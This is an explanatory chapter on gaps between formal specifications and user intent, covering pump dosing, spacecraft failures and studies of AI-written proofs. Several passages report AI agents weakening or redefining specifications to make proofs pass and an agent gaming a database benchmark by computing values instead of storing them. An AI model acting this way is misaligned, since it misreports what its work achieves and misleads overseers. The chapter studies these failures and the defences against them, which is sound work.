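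## Whether the specification says what the user meant

If the proof checker, the processor model and the hardware are all faultless, the infusion pump's limiter does what its theorem guarantees and keeps given + result ≤ LIMIT. A patient could still be harmed, because this property can be too weak, omit a requirement or be wrong.

A proof is vacuous if it is valid but its statement is so weak that even a useless program would satisfy it. For example, a medical pump's specification is too weak if it requires only that the total dose never exceed a limit. A pump that never gives a dose satisfies it. So does a function that ignores the nurse's request and returns LIMIT − given. If the limit is 10 millilitres, the patient has had 2 and the nurse asks for 1, that pump delivers 8.

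The property doesn't cover restarts. In the theorem, "given" is a number in the pump's memory, not the amount of fluid in the patient. Suppose the patient has had 8 of the 10 millilitres allowed when someone changes the battery, and the pump restarts with an empty log. "Given" is now 0, so the limiter allows another 10 and the patient gets 18 in total, even though the theorem still holds.

The property can also be wrong about units. Suppose the pharmacist sets a limit of 10 milligrams, the software treats it as 10 millilitres, and each millilitre contains 2 milligrams of the drug. The patient can then get 20 milligrams. The numbers in the theorem have no units, so the proof can't reveal the mistake.

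Let P be the set of everything the program can do, S everything the specification permits, and W everything the user would accept. A proof shows that P lies inside S. The user wants P to lie inside W, which follows if S lies inside W. Nobody can prove that S lies inside W, because nobody has written W down completely. A weak specification makes S too large, and a silent one covers only part of what happens to the pump. A wrong one puts the boundary of S in the wrong place, so it may also forbid things the user wants.

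### Errors in the requirements of spacecraft

In 1993 Robyn Lutz, of Iowa State University and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, published a study of 387 software errors that engineers had found in the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft during integration and system testing. Lutz classed 87 of the Voyager errors and 122 of the Galileo errors as safety-related.

Very few of the faults were coding mistakes inside a single module. Among safety-related faults where the software did the wrong thing, the main cause was that people had failed to recognise or understand a requirement (62% on Voyager and 79% on Galileo). Among those where the software didn't fit the rest of the spacecraft, the main cause was a misunderstanding about the hardware (67% on Voyager and 48% on Galileo).

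These figures show which errors remained after the ordinary checks on code. Proving that each module met its written requirements would have left most of the safety-related errors in place. The figures don't show how often programmers make each kind of mistake, because earlier tests had presumably removed many coding errors.

The Mars Polar Lander was probably lost to an error of this kind. NASA lost contact with it on 3 December 1999, shortly before it was due to land. Each of its three legs had a sensor to detect the ground, so that the software could switch off the engines at touchdown. In March 2000 a review board at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory reported that the engines had most likely switched off too early. When the legs unfolded about 1,500 metres up, the jolt could make a sensor briefly signal a touchdown, and the software would store that signal. When the software began to act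 on the sensors at 40 metres, the stored signal would have made it switch off the engines. The lander would then have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second.

The software requirements didn't include discarding earlier signals. A higher-level requirement did forbid using the sensor data until the lander was near the ground, but it didn't mention false signals, and the programmers didn't allow for them. A proof that the code met its software requirements could therefore have succeeded. A system test might have caught the fault, but a wiring error kept the sensors' signals from reaching the software during the leg test, and the engineers didn't repeat that test after correcting the wiring. The board couldn't be certain of the cause, because the lander sent no data during its descent.

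### Proofs of almost nothing

In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) measured what some AI-written proofs established. They had Claude Opus 4.7 attempt each of the 164 short Python exercises in HumanEval, a standard set, ten times. The model first wrote each program in Dafny, using a method and a prompt that other researchers had published in 2025.

Dafny accepted 99.1% of the 1,640 programs, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition (a statement of what must be true when a function finishes). Dafny had proved only general facts about these programs, such as that the function eventually stops. 1.9% had a postcondition that referred to a separately written specification. On two other sets of exercises, the shares were 2.7% and 2.3%.

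The 1.9% figure makes the proofs look worse than they were. The check behind it rejects a meaningful postcondition such as "the result is twice the input" if it doesn't refer to the separate file, and accepts a named condition that is always true. The 94.7% figure is better evidence, although the worked example in the prompt had no postcondition either, so the model may have copied its form.

In 92.6% of the attempts, the program also passed the usual tests, but only 1,270 programs passed a stricter set. At least 355 of the 1,625 programs that Dafny had accepted therefore failed the stricter tests.

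Vempaty and colleagues also built a system that rejects any program whose postcondition doesn't refer to the separate specification. When its fully proved programs were translated into Rust, 124 of 1,080 (11.5%) still failed hidden tests on one set of exercises, as did 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) on another. Some of these failures may come from mistakes in the translation or the tests rather than in the specification.

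Another check tests the specification more directly by turning the postcondition into a small program and seeing whether it accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones. On the second set of exercises, 1,316 programs had proofs and passed the hidden tests. Only 535 of them, or 41%, had specifications that passed both this check and a comparison of their preconditions with a reference. The specifications of the other 59% were flawed or at least different from the reference.

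People write faulty specifications too. CLEVER, the set of Lean programming problems on which Claude Code had done so well, has 161 short tasks, each with a human-written reference specification. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) had three AI agents write their own specifications for these tasks, try to prove them equivalent to the references, and explain any proof that failed. This revealed arguable errors in 80 of the 161 references. CLEVER's creators reviewed all the findings and accepted them. In another 13 tasks, the English description had a second, equally defensible reading. Each of these tasks takes only a few lines to describe, so the longer requirements for a pump would probably contain more such problems.

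Some evidence suggests that AI does better. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) examined specifications that language models wrote for VeriFast, a verification tool. About 92% of the preconditions and postconditions kept the intended behaviour, but only 31.4% of the functions could be verified, so the proof was the larger obstacle. Even with 92% of specifications correct, a program with 50 functions would have about four flawed ones.

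### Agents that change the question

An agent that has to prove a statement can make its job easier by weakening the statement. This happened early in the xv6 project, when the specification, definitions and proof of each kernel function were in one file. Kaashoek and Zeldovich report that agents would change a function's specification to make the proof easier. They would also redefine the terms it used, so that the postcondition became less useful or even vacuous.

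A vacuous theorem also survived until late in the project. It was meant to show that files stay consistent if the power fails. But it assumed that after every restart the computer had a fresh copy of the original disk, instead of the disk as it was when the power failed. An agent had recorded this in a design document, in a long list of minor details that the researchers hadn't read in full. They learned of it only when they asked an agent whether all the projects were finished.

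A theorem can also be useless because its assumptions are impossible. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example from the benchmark FaithformBench. An AI had to translate a deliberately false step into Lean: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 45, because 3ˣ⁺² is nine times 3ˣ. The AI made x a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so Lean would accept a proof of the false statement.

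Agents exploit weak tests in the same way. Lorica (2026), in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, retells a story from the computer scientist Ion Stoica about an agent that had to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that returns the value saved under a given name, or key. The agent's version was about six times faster and passed the tests, but it no longer stored data. The agent had noticed that the values in the benchmark followed a pattern, so its program calculated each value instead of looking it up.

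A one-line specification would have prevented this: if a user saves v under the key k and nobody changes it, reading k returns v. The agent could not have proved that its code met this specification for every possible v, because its formula worked only for the benchmark's values.

But that line doesn't cover power cuts. An agent could satisfy it by keeping all the data in memory and never writing to disk, which would also be faster. *From Token Bills to Benchmark Weeks* (2026) warns that AI-written data systems can pass a benchmark while breaking durability, the guarantee that saved data will survive a failure.

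Sometimes an agent makes an honest mistake that a proof can't detect. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote in SPARK, a version of Ada designed for proofs. The proof tool accepted all 49,280 proof obligations. In the code for SSH, a protocol for secure remote login, an agent had swapped two fields when calculating the encryption keys. Every proof succeeded, and so did the first exchange with OpenSSH, a widely used SSH program, but the first encrypted message failed. Two copies of the faulty program would probably have communicated without trouble, because both would have swapped the fields.

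### A limit on faithful translation

If an AI translates a hospital's English requirements into logic, the hospital would want a guarantee that the translation is faithful. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) proves that no AI can give this guarantee for every mathematical text.

Their argument uses a textbook with a numbered list of polynomials. The textbook's author picks one, p(n, x₁, …, xₖ), and defines N as the smallest natural number n for which p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. The author then sets r = 1/(N + 1) and notes that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

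The algebra is right for any number r. But if the equation has a solution for every n, then N doesn't exist and neither does r, so the remark is meaningless and a faithful translator should refuse to translate it. So the translator has to find out whether N exists.

No program can do this for every polynomial on the list. Mathematicians proved in 1970 that no program can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. That problem is as hard as the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will eventually stop. Deciding whether N exists is harder still, because it requires finding out whether the equation has no solution for some n.

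Bastounis and colleagues show that even a machine that could solve the halting problem would sometimes fail at faithful translation if the polynomials have enough variables. They then extend the result to every level of a hierarchy of increasingly hard problems, and informally describe the task as "harder than any computational problem."

Lean can accept the translation even when N doesn't exist. For the polynomial x₁ + x₂ − n, there is no N, because the equation has the solution x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 for every n. But Lean's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty, so the translation has N = 0 and r = 1. Lean accepts it because 4 = 1 + 2 + 1.

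Ordinary specifications can go wrong in the same way. In Lean, any number divided by zero is 0. If the pump's specification calculates the rate as volume divided by time, the rate is 0 when the time is zero, which is always below the limit. Engineers can avoid this by also requiring a proof that the time is greater than zero.

The theorem is about translating every possible text without error, so it doesn't imply that any particular text is hard to translate. Similarly, the halting problem doesn't prevent anyone from proving that the pump's loop over a finite log ends. The pump's requirements probably don't depend on an unsolvable polynomial problem. An AI could also accept a definition only if it had a proof that the thing defined exists, and otherwise ask a person. It would refuse some texts that it could have translated correctly, but a pump manufacturer could tolerate that.

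The theorem also assumes that there is a text to translate. If the hospital never mentioned restarts, even a perfect translation would leave them out.

Most of the paper's practical examples concern mathematics. In the written version of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, one bound requires four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean theorem requires five. The Lean proof therefore doesn't confirm every step of the written one, although this doesn't cast doubt on the final theorem that Lean checked. A pump manufacturer has no written proof to confirm and only needs the final statement to be right.

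Another of the paper's examples is more worrying for software, because the statements themselves were wrong. In spring 2026 Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into 45,000 verified Lean declarations. Other AI systems had done most of the checking that the translations were faithful. Meta reported formalising 56% of the target statements in one book, but a reader who examined the formalised statements couldn't find one without a fatal error.

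### Specifications that agents may not change

The simplest defence against an agent that weakens a specification is to put the specification where the agent can't edit it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich gave each kernel function separate files for its specification, machine code, proof, and links to other functions, so the agents could tell which files to leave alone. The comparator tool for Lean enforces a similar rule by checking that the AI proved exactly the user's statement.

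Definitions need the same protection. If the pump's specification uses the term "running" and an agent redefines "running" so that it is never true, the theorem about the rate becomes vacuous even though its text hasn't changed.

A protected specification can still be bad, and keeping specifications in separate files wouldn't alone have corrected the assumption about the fresh disk. Specifications also can't stay fixed for a whole project. Kaashoek and Zeldovich had to strengthen theirs many times before they could prove the theorem about `echo`. So a team would need a rule that agents may propose changes to the specifications but a person has to approve them.

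### Programs that should fail

Engineers can also test a specification on programs that it should reject, such as mutants, which are programs with a small deliberate fault. If a mutant still satisfies the specification, either the change was harmless or the specification is too weak.

The limiter's property fails this test. Two more conditions would fix it: the result must be no larger than the request, and either the result equals the request or the patient reaches the limit. Together with the original property, these conditions allow only one result for each valid input.

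| Function | Original property | With the two added conditions |
|---|---|---|
| min(request, LIMIT − given) | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| 0 | Satisfied | Violated |
| LIMIT − given | Satisfied | Violated |
| min(request, LIMIT) | Violated | Violated |

Even people who write about specifications can miss this kind of weakness. *The Specification Spectrum*, an essay on how precisely people tell AI what to build, gives an example test for a sorting function. The test checks that each number in the result is no larger than the next, so a function that always returned an empty list would pass.

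Mutants are less useful for the other two gaps. No change to the limiter would reveal the problem with restarts, because the model doesn't include restarts. That problem has to be found in the hazard analysis. Mutants wouldn't reveal the confusion between milligrams and millilitres either, because they would all use the same wrong unit.

Engineers can also test a specification by putting back a fault that someone has already fixed. If the proof still works, the specification doesn't cover that fault. If the proof fails, they should check that the fault is the reason, since an agent may fail to prove a true statement. The team that verified Signal's encryption restored two known faults.

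Two faults are a small sample. A specification that covered only half of all such faults would still have a one in four chance of catching both if they were chosen at random. With twenty faults, the chance of catching them all would be about one in a million. Known faults are also not a random sample, because they are the ones people have found.

### Examples that a nurse can judge

A nurse may not be able to read a formula but can judge an example. Suppose the nurse asks for 5 millilitres when only 2 remain under the daily limit, so the limiter delivers 2. The nurse might prefer the pump to refuse and sound an alarm, because otherwise the next nurse could assume the patient had received all 5. The added conditions in the table require the pump to deliver 2, so they would be wrong if the hospital wants the pump to refuse.

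Shuvendu Lahiri and colleagues at Microsoft Research have developed this idea under the name "user-intent formalization". In 2022 they introduced TiCoder, which uses a language model to generate both code and tests. The user says whether each proposed test is right, and the system discards code that conflicts with the answers. In an experiment with short Python tasks, the system's first choice of program was correct for 48% of tasks before any answers, 70% after one, and 85% after up to five. The user was simulated and always knew what was wanted, so real users would probably gain less.

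In 2024 Lahiri applied a similar method to Dafny specifications. The method has the verifier prove that the specification accepts the right answer to an example and rejects a changed one. For the limiter, the specification should accept 2 in the nurse's example and reject 3. It should also reject 0, which the original property doesn't. Lahiri's automatic scores mostly agreed with people's judgements of the same specifications, and in some cases revealed mistakes in those judgements.

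*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) also checks translations with examples, which it finds through fuzzing and active learning, where the program selects the most informative examples. It treats ambiguity as a separate problem, because two different translations can both be faithful to the English, and only the user can choose between them.

Examples work best for gaps that somebody can think to ask about. An AI that doesn't know that pumps restart probably won't ask what should happen after a restart. Examples also help catch impossible assumptions. A single realistic input that satisfies every precondition shows that they can all be true together. The false theorem about 3ˣ would have failed this check.

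### One theorem about the whole system

Kaashoek and Zeldovich's theorem about `echo hello world` reduces the number of specifications that people have to trust. The proof includes a specification for every kernel function, and an agent could have made any of these too weak. But the proofs of a function's callers rely on its specification, and the proof of the final theorem relies on all the specifications. If one lacks a necessary fact, the final proof fails, so Kaashoek and Zeldovich could spend less time checking the intermediate specifications.

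The final theorem also covers restarts. If a user saves the word "again" in a file, switches the computer off and on, and searches the file for the letter "a", the computer should print "again" or one of the permitted errors. The proof couldn't have assumed a fresh disk after the restart, because the file would have been gone.

The theorem is only a safety property, meaning it covers what the program must never do, so Kaashoek and Zeldovich suggest running xv6 and typing the command to check that it prints anything at all. A single test is enough to show that it can.

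For the pump, an end-to-end theorem might state that if a nurse selects morphine, enters 5 millilitres an hour and presses start, the software commands that rate until someone presses stop or one of a list of alarms sounds. A nurse could read this and notice that it doesn't mention the battery. But each theorem covers only the behaviour it describes, and the xv6 theorem, for example, describes only a handful of commands. A pump with hundreds of requirements might need dozens of these theorems, and somebody would have to notice if one was missing.

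### Comparison with something independent

The swapped fields in the SSH code were discovered because OpenSSH's programmers had implemented the same standard independently. Engineers could check the pump by asking a pharmacist to calculate several doses by hand, then measuring how much of the drug the pump delivers. This would reveal the confusion between milligrams and millilitres, as long as the pharmacist didn't use the pump's own figures.

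When no independent program exists, two people or AI models can each write a specification from the same description and try to prove the two equivalent. Sosso and colleagues tried this with Claude on the 80 CLEVER tasks that have sound reference specifications. Over two runs, Claude wrote a defensible specification for 77 of the tasks but could prove only 61 equivalent to the reference. Most of the differences came from unclear English. They then asked Claude to list every reasonable reading of 105 tasks, and it produced 290 specifications, of which only 15 matched the reference.

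This is a frustrating way to score an AI, because a good answer can fail. It is more useful to a manufacturer, who can ask the hospital about each difference. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both authors may have misread the description in the same way. Any two specifications that no program could satisfy are also equivalent, so two specifications can be proved equivalent even if both are useless.

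AI reviewers can help find faults in specifications. The agents in the CLEVER audit found 80, whereas an earlier check with automatically generated tests flagged only 18. But if an AI reviewer finds no faults, that is not strong evidence that the specification is right. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study of specifications for Verus in which AI judges missed a quarter of the failures. They work for a company that sells verification services, so they have an interest in stressing the need for experts, but the failure of Meta's textbook project supports their point.

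### Properties that need little explanation

Some properties are so widely wanted that nobody has to ask the user about them. Almost every program should avoid crashing or reading memory that doesn't belong to it. An operating system should prevent user programs from corrupting the kernel. Because so many products share these properties, a mistake in their definitions has a good chance of being found.

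Other properties follow from what a type of program is for. Compressing a file and then decompressing it should give back the original. In Lorica's example of a payment system, money shouldn't disappear during a transfer and nobody should pay twice for one purchase. When programmers rewrite a program to make it faster, the old version can serve as the specification.

Even these properties leave out some of what the user meant. A "compressor" that returned every file unchanged would satisfy the rule that decompression must restore the original, and a faithful rewrite reproduces the old program's mistakes. But people can usually name what is missing and measure it separately.

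*The Specification Spectrum* argues that a complete specification for a messy real-world application is often longer and harder to write than the program itself. That is probably true of a specification that covers everything a nurse expects from a pump, but a manufacturer can begin with a few properties whose violation could kill someone. The software should never crash while the pump is running, the motor should stop when a nurse presses stop, and a restart should never erase the record of earlier doses. The right behavior is less obvious when a patient in severe pain has reached the daily limit, and doctors and nurses have to decide it before anyone can write the theorem.
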